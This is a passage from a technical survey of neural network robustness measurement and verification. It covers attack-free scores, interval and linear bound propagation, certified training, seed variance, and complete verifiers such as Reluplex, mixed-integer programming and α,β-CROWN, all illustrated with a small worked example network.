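The reply answers Goodfellow's counterexample but not his whole objection. He had already accepted that CLEVER might work for a user who knows what is masking the gradient and can remove it. His concern was accidental masking that nobody has noticed, but the experiment used two steps that the researchers had added themselves. A high score is therefore evidence of robustness only if the tester has also checked for masking.

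### Entropy, dropout and curvature

The ISO/IEC draft lists three other measures that concern the network's confidence or the shape of its output. Shannon entropy measures how spread out the class probabilities are:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes are equally likely. A network can be very confident in a label that a small change would flip, so low entropy across all predictions does not guarantee the greater robustness that the draft links it with. At (1, 0.5), the example network gives class A a probability of 73%, with an entropy of 0.84 bits. Multiplying both scores by 1,000 brings the entropy almost to zero without changing the radius.

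Monte Carlo dropout measures how much a network's output varies when randomly chosen units are switched off. Dropout is usually active only during training, but here the tester leaves it on, runs the same input many times and calculates the variance of the predictions. According to the draft, low variance is a sign of robustness, and the repeated runs take a lot of computation.

Dropout changes the network rather than the input, so its results can disagree with how stable the classification is under input changes. Suppose each of the two units in the example network has a 10% chance of being off. Class B wins when only the first unit is off, which happens in 9% of runs. This is true at both (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.01), although the radius is 0.5 at the first point and 0.01 at the second.

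Curvature analysis assumes that real data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The argument is that a robust network maps this surface to a simple output surface, so lower curvature suggests greater robustness. But curvature alone cannot determine the radius. The example network's margin is linear around both of the points above, yet their radii differ by a factor of 50.

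The ISO/IEC draft advises using curvature, and scores that estimate the steepest slope by extreme value theory, only to compare models, not to assess one model in absolute terms. CLEVER is one of these extreme-value scores, although the draft cites a later method, SMART, as its example. The draft covers entropy and dropout in the same clause as failure probability, and the pass mark in that clause is a critical failure probability. Neither entropy nor dropout produces a failure probability, so the draft doesn't make clear how a tester should set a threshold for them.

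### Attack-free scores and AutoAttack rankings

Some recent scores don't sample perturbations at all. Song and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, use only ordinary test inputs and the features that the network computes just before its final decision. They group the inputs by predicted class and measure two distances. The intra-class distance is the average distance from an input's features to the centre of its class, and the inter-class distance is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. The score, called the Robustness Difference Index, is:

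RDI = (inter − intra) / (the larger of the two)

With an inter-class distance of 6 and an intra-class distance of 2, RDI is 4/6, or 0.67. Higher values mean the classes form tighter, more widely separated groups.

The weakness of this approach is that it has no equivalent of CLEVER's slope. Well-separated features give little protection if a tiny change to the input can move them a long way. The case for using RDI therefore depends on how closely its scores match attack results in practice.

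Song and colleagues compared the sampled stability score with four attacks on five image datasets. They report that it correlated strongly with the attack results and took about a thirtieth of the computing time of a PGD test. They did not use AutoAttack, and some of their attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, they allowed changes of up to 0.1 but ran PGD for ten steps of 0.0025, which can move a pixel by only 0.025 from its starting value. Agreement with such a weak attack is limited evidence that the score reflects worst-case robustness.

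Talluri compared an RDI score with AutoAttack on ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the published scores, the two rankings agree on 42 of the 45 pairs, so τ is 0.87. In each of the other three pairs, the networks' robust accuracies differ by about half a percentage point or less. However, Talluri states in the text that τ is 0.82 for the full screening procedure and 0.78 for RDI alone.

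The paper also gives conflicting times for a full AutoAttack run, about 360 seconds in one place and 5,420 seconds for the largest network in another. RDI took about 12 seconds, which makes it about 30 times faster by the first figure, as the paper states, but about 450 times faster by the second. Talluri used a different formula from Song and colleagues, with distances between pairs of class centres, and tuned the cut-offs for "high" and "low" robustness on the same ten networks.

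RobustBench also excludes most defences that work by masking, so the comparison does not show how RDI would score them. The result suggests that RDI could help sort similar networks before a full attack test, but ten networks from one leaderboard are too few to justify skipping the attack.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) proposes a score that does take the input into account. It is based on Fisher information, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to a small change in the input. The paper reports that the score correlates strongly with adversarial vulnerability on photographs and medical images, and presents it as a complement to attacks. However, Fisher information also depends on the network's confidence, which is a reason for caution. For a two-class network, its largest value in any direction is p(1 − p) times the squared ℓ2 length of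 the margin's gradient, where p is the probability of the predicted class. For the example network at (1, 0.5), this value is 0.79. Multiplying both class scores by 1,000 reduces it almost to zero, again without changing the radius.

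## Proofs by bounding every layer

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network on which a strong attack, PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts, failed to find an adversarial example that existed. The attack found no change of up to 0.1 per pixel that altered the network's answer for a handwritten 8, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network answer "two". A proof of local robustness has to rule out all adversarial examples within the allowed range, including those that attacks miss.

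Many verifiers prove robustness by over-approximation. They compute a region that contains every output the network can produce from the perturbation set, then check whether the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that region. If it does, the network is locally robust. If another class scores higher somewhere in the region, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output. Such a verifier is sound but not complete, although splitting the problem into cases can make it complete. A smaller region allows more proofs but usually takes longer to compute.

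### Interval bounds

The simplest region is a box. In interval bound propagation (IBP), the verifier works through the network one layer at a time and records a lowest and a highest possible value for every number. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each input value starts out between x − ε and x + ε. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W, adds constants b and applies ReLU. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre and its radius, which is half its width:

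new centre = W × centre + b

new radius = |W| × radius

Here |W| is W with its minus signs removed, because a negative weight widens the result as much as a positive one of the same size. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both ends of each interval. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

Take the example network at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.4. The sum x1 + x2 has centre 1.5 and radius 0.8, so it lies between 0.7 and 2.3. The difference x1 − x2 has centre 0.5 and the same radius, so it lies between −0.3 and 1.3. After ReLU, A is at least 0.7 and B is at most 1.3. The margin is therefore at least −0.6, which proves nothing. For any ε up to 0.75, the bound is:

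margin ≥ (1.5 − 2ε) − (0.5 + 2ε) = 1 − 4ε

This is positive only when ε is below 0.25, which is half the true radius of 0.5.

The true lowest margin is 1 − 2ε, or 0.2 at ε = 0.4. The interval bound is too low because A is smallest when x1 is 0.6 and B is largest when x1 is 1.4, and x1 cannot have both values at once. A box does not record which values depend on the same input.

The error can grow quickly with depth. Suppose one layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the next computes half their sum and half their difference, which are x1 and x2 again. The true ranges are the same as at the start, but the computed intervals are twice as wide. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true ranges.

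Gowal and colleagues remove some of this error at the last layer. If that layer is a weighted sum, the verifier can bound the margin directly instead of bounding each score and subtracting. Suppose the layer computes two scores, 2h and h, from a value h between 1 and 3. Bounding the scores separately gives a margin of at least 2 − 3 = −1. Bounding the margin directly gives at least 1, because 2h − h = h.

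### Linear bounds and backward substitution

Linear relaxation avoids much of the looseness of box bounds by recording how each value depends on the inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a widely used version. DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) works similarly.

The only obstacle is ReLU, since everything else in a simple network is already linear. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values that can enter a particular ReLU. If l is positive, the ReLU passes its input unchanged. If u is negative, it always outputs zero. Neither case causes any error. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

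α × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

Here z is the input to the ReLU, and α is a slope that the verifier can set between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and forms a triangle with the graph's two segments. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph (a region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points).

The verifier then works backwards from the margin:

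1. Find l and u for every ReLU, by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers.
2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last ReLU outputs.
3. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line.
4. Express the result in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat until only the network's inputs are left.
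5. Calculate the lowest value of this expression over the perturbation set.

The last step is easy because the expression has the form a·x + c, where a is a list of coefficients and c is a constant. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, give its lowest value as:

a·x₀ + c − ε × ‖a‖_q

Here x₀ is the original input. For an ℓ∞ limit, ‖a‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and for an ℓ2 limit, it is the square root of the sum of their squares.

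In the example network at ε = 0.4, the ReLU in A is stable, so A is exactly x1 + x2. The ReLU in B is unstable, with l = −0.3 and u = 1.3. Its upper line has a slope of 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125, so:

margin ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.8125 × (x1 − x2 + 0.3)

margin ≥ 0.1875 × x1 + 1.8125 × x2 − 0.24375

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.05, at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.1. This is positive, which proves the network is robust at 0.4. Most of the effect of x1 has cancelled out. The bound is still below the true minimum of 0.2 because B's upper line gives 0.65 at that point, while B is only 0.5.

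The same calculation for any ε from 0.25 to 0.5 gives a bound of 1.25 − 3ε, which proves robustness below about 0.417. Below 0.25, both ReLUs are stable and the linear bound is exact:

| ε | Interval bound | Linear bound | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 |

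At 0.45, both methods return "inconclusive" even though the property holds.

CROWN also works with other activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, because straight lines can bound those curves from above and below. Zhang and colleagues calculated a proved radius for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

Linear relaxation requires the network's weights and the exact input, which their owners, such as a company and a hospital, may not want to show each other. Song and colleagues developed a cryptographic version that reveals only the final bound, and only to the owner of the data. It took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. Song and colleagues warn that small numerical errors build up during backward substitution and can change the sign of a bound close to zero, which would make a proof invalid.

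### Zonotopes

Zonotopes are another way to keep track of shared inputs. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables that range independently from −1 to 1. At ε = 0.4, x1 is 1 + 0.4e₁ and x2 is 0.5 + 0.4e₂, so their difference is exactly 0.5 + 0.4e₁ − 0.4e₂. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds a new term for the gap between them. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this method, known as DeepZ, is a form of linear relaxation in which the upper and lower lines must have the same slope. For the example network, it gives the same bound of 0.05, because only B's upper line affects the result.

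### Choosing the slope of the lower line

CROWN and DeepPoly allow the upper and lower lines to have different slopes. CROWN chooses the lower line separately for each neuron to keep the area between the lines small. For a ReLU whose input lies between −0.3 and 1.3, the area is 1.04 with a lower slope of 0, 0.39 with parallel lines, and 0.24 with a lower slope of 1. Zhang and colleagues report that this choice raised the proved radius by up to 26% compared with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines.

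The smallest area does not always give the best bound. Suppose the final margin is ReLU(z) − z/2, with z again between −0.3 and 1.3. The true minimum is 0. A lower line with slope 1 gives a bound of −0.15 and one with slope 0 gives −0.65, but one with slope 0.5 gives 0.

Newer verifiers therefore optimise the slopes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how α-CROWN does this with gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the slopes in the direction that raises the bound. α-CROWN optimises the bounds on the intermediate and final layers together. Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the verifier can stop at any time and still have a sound bound. In the example network, optimising the slopes would not change the bound because the bound does not use B's lower line.

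### The convex barrier

Better slopes can improve a bound only up to a limit. A verifier reaches that limit by replacing every unstable ReLU with its full triangle and finding the exact lowest margin that the triangles allow. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately in this way can give a better bound. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and it applies to Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and several methods that start from a different form of the problem.

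The linear bound for the example network is already at the barrier, because its intervals for x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are exact and its upper line is the top of the triangle. Therefore, no choice of slopes can prove robustness between 0.417 and 0.5.

Salman and colleagues then measured how much the barrier matters in practice. Finding the best possible bound takes two linear programs for every neuron, so they used a cluster of 1,000 processors, and their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. These are some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, with their error rates converted to accuracies. The fast method is a linear relaxation by Wong and Kolter:

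| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | Verified, fast method | Verified, best possible relaxation | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 97.95% | 24.15% | 34.30% | 79.63% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 96.67% | 28.66% | 38.41% | 84.14% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 95.91% | 81.68% | 82.76% | 86.61% |

How weak the relaxation is depends heavily on the network. For the networks with ordinary and adversarial training, the best possible relaxation raised verified accuracy by about ten points but left it about 45 points below the attack result. The network in the last row had been trained to be easy to verify, and both methods came close to its true worst case, which was 85.55% according to an exact solver.

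Salman and colleagues give three reasons the bounds are loose. Each layer's bounds are computed as if all its neurons could reach their extremes at once, loose bounds in early layers loosen later ones, and every unstable ReLU adds some error.

It is possible to get past the barrier without considering several neurons together. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduces a tighter relaxation that encloses a neuron as a function of all its separate inputs, where the triangle uses only their weighted sum. In the example network at ε = 0.4, this allows a better upper bound on B:

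B ≤ (x1 − 0.1) − 0.625 × (x2 − 0.1)

Subtracting this from x1 + x2 cancels x1 and gives a lowest possible margin of 0.2, which is exact. On larger networks, a fast algorithm that uses such bounds proved more than the best possible method limited by the barrier. Current verifiers also combine linear bounds with extra constraints and case splitting.

### Putting the bound into training

Many networks are hard to verify because they were not trained to be easy to verify. Certified training addresses this by including the bound in the training loss. Because the bound is proved, it may overestimate the worst-case loss but can never underestimate it, which adversarial training may do.

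Gowal and colleagues did this with interval bounds. For each training image, they calculated the range of every score and built a worst-case list, with the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. They then combined two losses:

loss = κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores)

At ε = 0.4, the example network has ordinary scores of 1.5 and 0.5, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.31. Its worst-case scores are 0.7 and 1.3, with a loss of 1.04. If κ is 0.5, the total is 0.68, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this total.

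Training is unstable if it starts with the full perturbation size ε. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ordinary training (κ = 1 and ε = 0), then slowly lowered κ to 0.5 and raised ε to its final value. Making that final value larger than the ε used in testing sometimes gives better results.

The networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with interval bounds beat the best earlier ones, although many researchers had expected such loose bounds to be too weak for this purpose. Verified accuracy rose from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They also trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Its verified accuracy at ε = 1/255 was only 6.13%, but a classifier that always gave the same answer would have scored 0.1%.

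They used an exact solver for the final check of networks on the smaller datasets, because a network trained with one kind of bound is often easy to verify only with that kind. Judging every network by interval bounds would have favoured their own networks, which were trained with those bounds.

### Why loose bounds often train better

Training can change a network so that a loose bound becomes tight. Suppose the weight on x1 in the example network is a number w instead of 1:

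A = ReLU(w × x1 + x2)

B = ReLU(w × x1 − x2)

As long as x1 is positive, w has no effect on the label, because x1 adds the same amount to both sums. But w does affect the interval bound. With w = 1, intervals prove robustness for ε below 0.25. With w = 0.5, the bound is 1 − 3ε, which proves robustness for ε below 0.333. With w = 0, the scores depend only on x2, and intervals prove robustness up to the true radius of 0.5. Certified training pushes w towards zero because x1 makes the bound worse without helping to separate the classes.

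This explains how interval bounds can work, but tighter bounds seem to have the same advantage and start with less error. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) argues that, besides being tight, a bound should change smoothly as the weights change and not be too sensitive to them. Otherwise, the gradient is a poor guide to how the weights should change.

CROWN's choice of slope can make its bounds jump. Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and u. If u is slightly below 1, a lower slope of 0 gives the smaller area, and the lowest value on the line is 0. If u is slightly above 1, a slope of 1 gives the smaller area, and the lowest value is −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore lower the bound by a whole unit. In measurements on a five-layer MNIST network, CROWN's bounds jumped more often than those of other relaxations. DeepZ has no such jumps, but its bounds were highly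 sensitive from very early in training. The paper says this is why DeepZ trains badly even though its bounds are tight. Interval bounds also take much less computation, so researchers can train larger networks and try more settings.

Interval bounds still come at a price. A network that has to keep all its intervals narrow cannot use some patterns that would help it classify clean images. Recent methods relax this requirement by mixing interval bounds with attacks. SABR uses an attack to find a harmful point, then calculates interval bounds for a small box around it instead of for the whole perturbation set. MTL-IBP computes both losses and takes a weighted average:

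loss = v × (worst-case loss from intervals) + (1 − v) × (loss under a PGD attack)

Setting v = 1 gives pure interval training, and v = 0 gives adversarial training. Neither SABR's loss nor this average is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training have interval bounds at their core.

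### Verified accuracy in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which formed the basis of a test in the 2026 competition. They include TinyImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes. A verifier that combines linear bounds with case splitting had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Images and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timed out |
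|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the better network is proven robust on just over a third of the test images, and it misclassifies more than 40% of them even when they are unaltered. At 2/255, both proven accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images are much higher.

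Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out, which can affect comparisons between networks. At 2/255, the standard network has a higher verified accuracy than the wide one. But if all the unresolved images were robust, the standard network would reach 72.62% and the wide one 74.61%. The results therefore show which network is easier to verify, but not which is more robust.

### Comparing training methods fairly

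Settings such as κ, v and the training value of ε let developers trade clean accuracy for verified accuracy. Most papers publish a single combination of settings for each method, so a comparison may depend more on that choice than on the method. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched the whole range for the best combinations. They ran 300 trials for each method on each benchmark and kept every network that no other network beat on both accuracies.

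Older methods did much better after this tuning. CROWN-IBP (2020) uses interval bounds for the inner layers and linear bounds for the output. In a 2025 benchmark, it had reached 67.60% clean accuracy and 57.11% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues reached 76.33% and 60.94%. The newer methods still did best at this limit, where SABR generally had higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP had slightly higher verified accuracy.

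Verified accuracy at 8/255 has improved little. Well-tuned plain interval training reached 35.35%, almost the same as the 35.44% in the original MTL-IBP paper. The best figure in Ladner and colleagues' table, 35.49%, is only about 3.5 points higher than Gowal and colleagues' 2018 result. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, plain interval training reached 94.00%, at least as good as any of the newer methods. Researchers who claim large gains from a new loss at these perturbation limits should show that they tuned plain interval training just as carefully.

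Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. They followed it in their main experiments so they could compare their results with earlier ones. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, the resulting networks were always worse on the test images than those tuned on them directly. Published accuracies are therefore probably too high as estimates for new images, although the individual proofs remain valid.

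### Variation between random seeds

Random choices during training can also affect a comparison. Le and Cao found a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points in the verified accuracy of their MNIST networks. They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of the Martian surface. Clean accuracy varied by only 0.2 points, but verified accuracy varied by 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on ε.

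Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in provable robustness. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and none included confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that many of these gains may be no larger than the variation between random seeds.

That conclusion probably goes too far for certified training. They tested ordinarily trained networks at values of ε where the share of proved images falls steeply. On MNIST, the average share dropped from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a small difference in typical radius could produce a large difference in verified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their certified networks with three seeds each and found a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points. Three seeds are few, but the difference from ordinary networks is so large that the figure for those networks is a poor guide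 to certified ones.

Choosing the best seed may not help either. Le and Cao split their 100 test images into two halves and compared how the ten networks ranked on each. On MNIST, the correlation between the two halves was at least 0.966. On the Mars images, it fell as low as 0.31, so a network that looked unusually robust on one half often looked ordinary on the other. Chance may explain part of the low correlation, since each half had only 50 images.

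A proof about one trained network holds regardless of how networks trained from other random seeds would behave, but showing that one training method is better than another requires results from several seeds. Le and Cao ask researchers to publish confidence intervals with those results.

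## Complete verification by solvers and case splitting

At ε = 0.45, linear bounds guarantee only that the example network's lowest margin around (1, 0.5) is at least −0.1. The network is in fact robust, with a true lowest margin of 0.1, but this bound is too loose to prove it. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample in such cases.

Complete verification is possible because a ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is known. If a verifier fixes the sign for every ReLU in a network, the network becomes linear, and a linear program finds the lowest margin exactly. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ sign patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and complete verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of them.

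### Why exact verification is hard

No method is likely to be fast on every network, because a network can encode 3-SAT, a logic problem that no known method solves quickly for every formula. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", in which each variable is true or false. Solving it means determining whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

To turn a formula into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes one hidden unit:

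ReLU(c − a − b)

This unit outputs 1 if the clause is false (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it equals 1 only when every clause is true.

The inputs could also be fractions. Setting all three variables to 0.5 makes the unit output 0, as if the clause were true. A second output prevents this by adding up the following term for each variable x:

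ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

Between 0 and 1, the term is zero only at 0 and 1 themselves. The verifier must then determine whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second output at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast for all networks could also be used to solve all formulas quickly.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in NP, but anyone can confirm a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) states this result for all networks built from ReLUs and similar piecewise-linear functions. The result describes the worst case. Developers do not train their networks to encode logic puzzles, and verifiers decide many practical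 cases in seconds.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced an influential early solver in *Reluplex* (2017). It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, so that it can handle ReLUs. Reluplex gives every ReLU an input variable and an output variable and lets the two disagree for a while:

1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the ReLUs.
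2. Look for a ReLU whose output does not match its input. If there is none, the values are a counterexample.
3. Repair the mismatch by changing one of the two values, then restore the linear constraints.
4. If the same ReLU keeps breaking, split the problem into two cases, one for each sign of its input.

If no case has a solution, the property holds. The solver saves time by splitting only on ReLUs that it cannot repair.

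For the example network at ε = 0.45, the solver looks for an input where B is greater than A. It might start at (1, 0.5) with A = 1.5 and B = 2, which is allowed as long as the solver ignores the ReLUs. But B should be 0.5 there, and correcting that value makes B smaller than A. After a few failed repairs, the solver splits on the sign of x1 − x2 and finds no solution in either case.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, with five inputs that describe the two aircraft and five outputs that score the advisories. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Properties like this cover a range of encounters instead of only inputs close to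 a single one.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In their 2026 competition, three verifiers decided all 186 ACAS Xu checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. The verifier PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs. Some of this improvement comes from faster computers.

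### ReLUs as integer constraints

Another approach hands the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) did this in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. The output y then needs one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

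y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u × a

y ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force y to be 0. The four inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no extra variable.

In the example network at ε = 0.45, only the ReLU in B is unstable, with l = −0.4 and u = 1.4. The optimiser minimises x1 + x2 − B. The lowest value is 0.1 with a = 1 and 1.1 with a = 0, so the exact lowest margin is 0.1.

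If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the same inequalities describe the triangle from linear relaxation, and the lowest value is again −0.1. Optimisers solve this easier version first and use it to rule out cases, so l and u matter a great deal. With loose limits of −10 and 10, the program would still reach the right answer, but the lowest value in the easier version would be −4.65 instead of −0.1. On a network with thousands of unstable ReLUs, limits this loose can make the search impractically slow.

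### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers use branch and bound, which combines fast bounds with case splitting. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the basic procedure, and it works roughly like this:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the margin with a fast method such as linear relaxation.
2. If the bound is positive, this case is proved.
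3. If not, choose an unstable ReLU and split the case into two, one where its input is positive and one where it is negative.
4. Repeat for each new case until all are proved or one of them yields a counterexample.

For the example network at ε = 0.45, the lower bound of −0.1 on the margin is too weak to prove robustness, so the verifier splits on the sign of x1 − x2. Where x1 − x2 is positive, B equals x1 − x2 and the margin is 2 × x2, which is at least 0.1. Where it is zero or negative, B is 0 and the margin is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.6. Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover every input, so the network is robust at 0.45.

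The bound of 0.6 ignores part of what the verifier knows. It comes from the point (0.55, 0.05), where x1 − x2 is positive, so that point does not belong to this case at all. The method β-CROWN puts the missing information back by adding a multiple of the split condition:

margin ≥ x1 + x2 + β × (x1 − x2), for any β ≥ 0

This is valid because x1 − x2 is never positive in this case, so the added term can only lower the result. With β = 1, the right-hand side becomes 2 × x1, which is at least 1.1, the exact minimum for the case. The verifier adjusts β by gradient ascent, as it does the slopes of the relaxation.

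The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, is named after these two adjustable quantities. It runs on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once, and adds constraints that tighten the relaxation. For smaller networks it can also use a mixed-integer program, taking l and u from its own optimised bounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition called Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. This reduced running time by more than half on some control problems.

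Good bounds keep the number of cases far below the number of sign patterns. Ren and colleagues recorded the search trees that α,β-CROWN built for five image classifiers and report sizes from 163 to 2,535 cases. They found that the bound usually rises with every split. For four of the networks, more than 97% of the paths through the tree had no drop in the bound, and for the fifth, 72% had none. The bound can fall because the verifier searches for new slopes after each split and may find worse ones. Since the bound mostly rises, a verifier can make several splits at once and skip the cases in between, which saved 17% to 30% of the time on average.

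### Splitting inputs, pixels and layers

A verifier can also split the range of an input. This suits networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, which have five. In the example network at ε = 0.45, x1 runs from 0.55 to 1.45. Cutting this range at 0.775 and at 1 gives three pieces with lower bounds of 0.02, 0.065 and 0.1. All three are positive, so this split also proves robustness, but it needs one more piece than the split on the ReLU. With 3,072 inputs, cutting one range at a time achieves very little.

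Under an ℓ0 limit, it is natural to split the set of pixels that may change. An attacker who can change any five pixels of a 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets to choose from. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) proves many of these sets safe together, splits a group only if its bound fails, and sends the few remaining cases to a mixed-integer solver. For five-pixel changes, it verified 87.2% of the candidate images on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier method, and took 75 seconds on average.

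Verifying large networks can also exhaust a computer's memory. Duong's *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* splits a network into parts and verifies each one under an assumption about the values it receives. If an assumption is too loose, the method refines it and tries again. In tests on 140 properties of seven networks, it verified nearly seven times as many properties as existing tools.

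### Finding the robustness radius

A complete verifier answers the closed question of whether a network is robust at a given ε. Binary search turns this into an answer to the open question of how large ε can be. It works because a network that is robust at one ε is robust at every smaller one. Suppose the radius of the example network at (1, 0.5) is known to lie between 0 and 1.2. Each query tests the middle of the remaining range:

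| ε | Answer | Radius lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | counterexample | 0 and 0.6 |
| 0.3 | proof | 0.3 and 0.6 |
| 0.45 | proof | 0.45 and 0.6 |
| 0.525 | counterexample | 0.45 and 0.525 |
| 0.4875 | proof | 0.4875 and 0.525 |

Linear bounds are enough for the proof at 0.3, but the proofs at 0.45 and 0.4875 need the split. Eleven queries narrow the range to less than 0.001. The lower end is always proved and the upper end has an actual counterexample, so the search is useful even if it stops early.

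Most verifiers waste work by starting every query from scratch. For example, if a verifier establishes at ε = 0.6 that no counterexample has x1 < x2, the same is true at ε = 0.45, where the perturbation set is smaller. The verifier can therefore skip the case x1 < x2 at 0.45. It could not reuse such a result from 0.45 at 0.6.

Elsaleh and colleagues built this kind of reuse into Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They searched for the radius of each of 1,000 MNIST images to a precision of 0.001, using a small fully connected network. Reuse cut the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185. More than four out of five images still remained unsolved, which shows how much harder it is to find an exact radius than to get a yes-or-no answer at one ε.

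### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In 2025, α,β-CROWN finished first among seven tools, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, reported that α,β-CROWN had won every competition since 2021.

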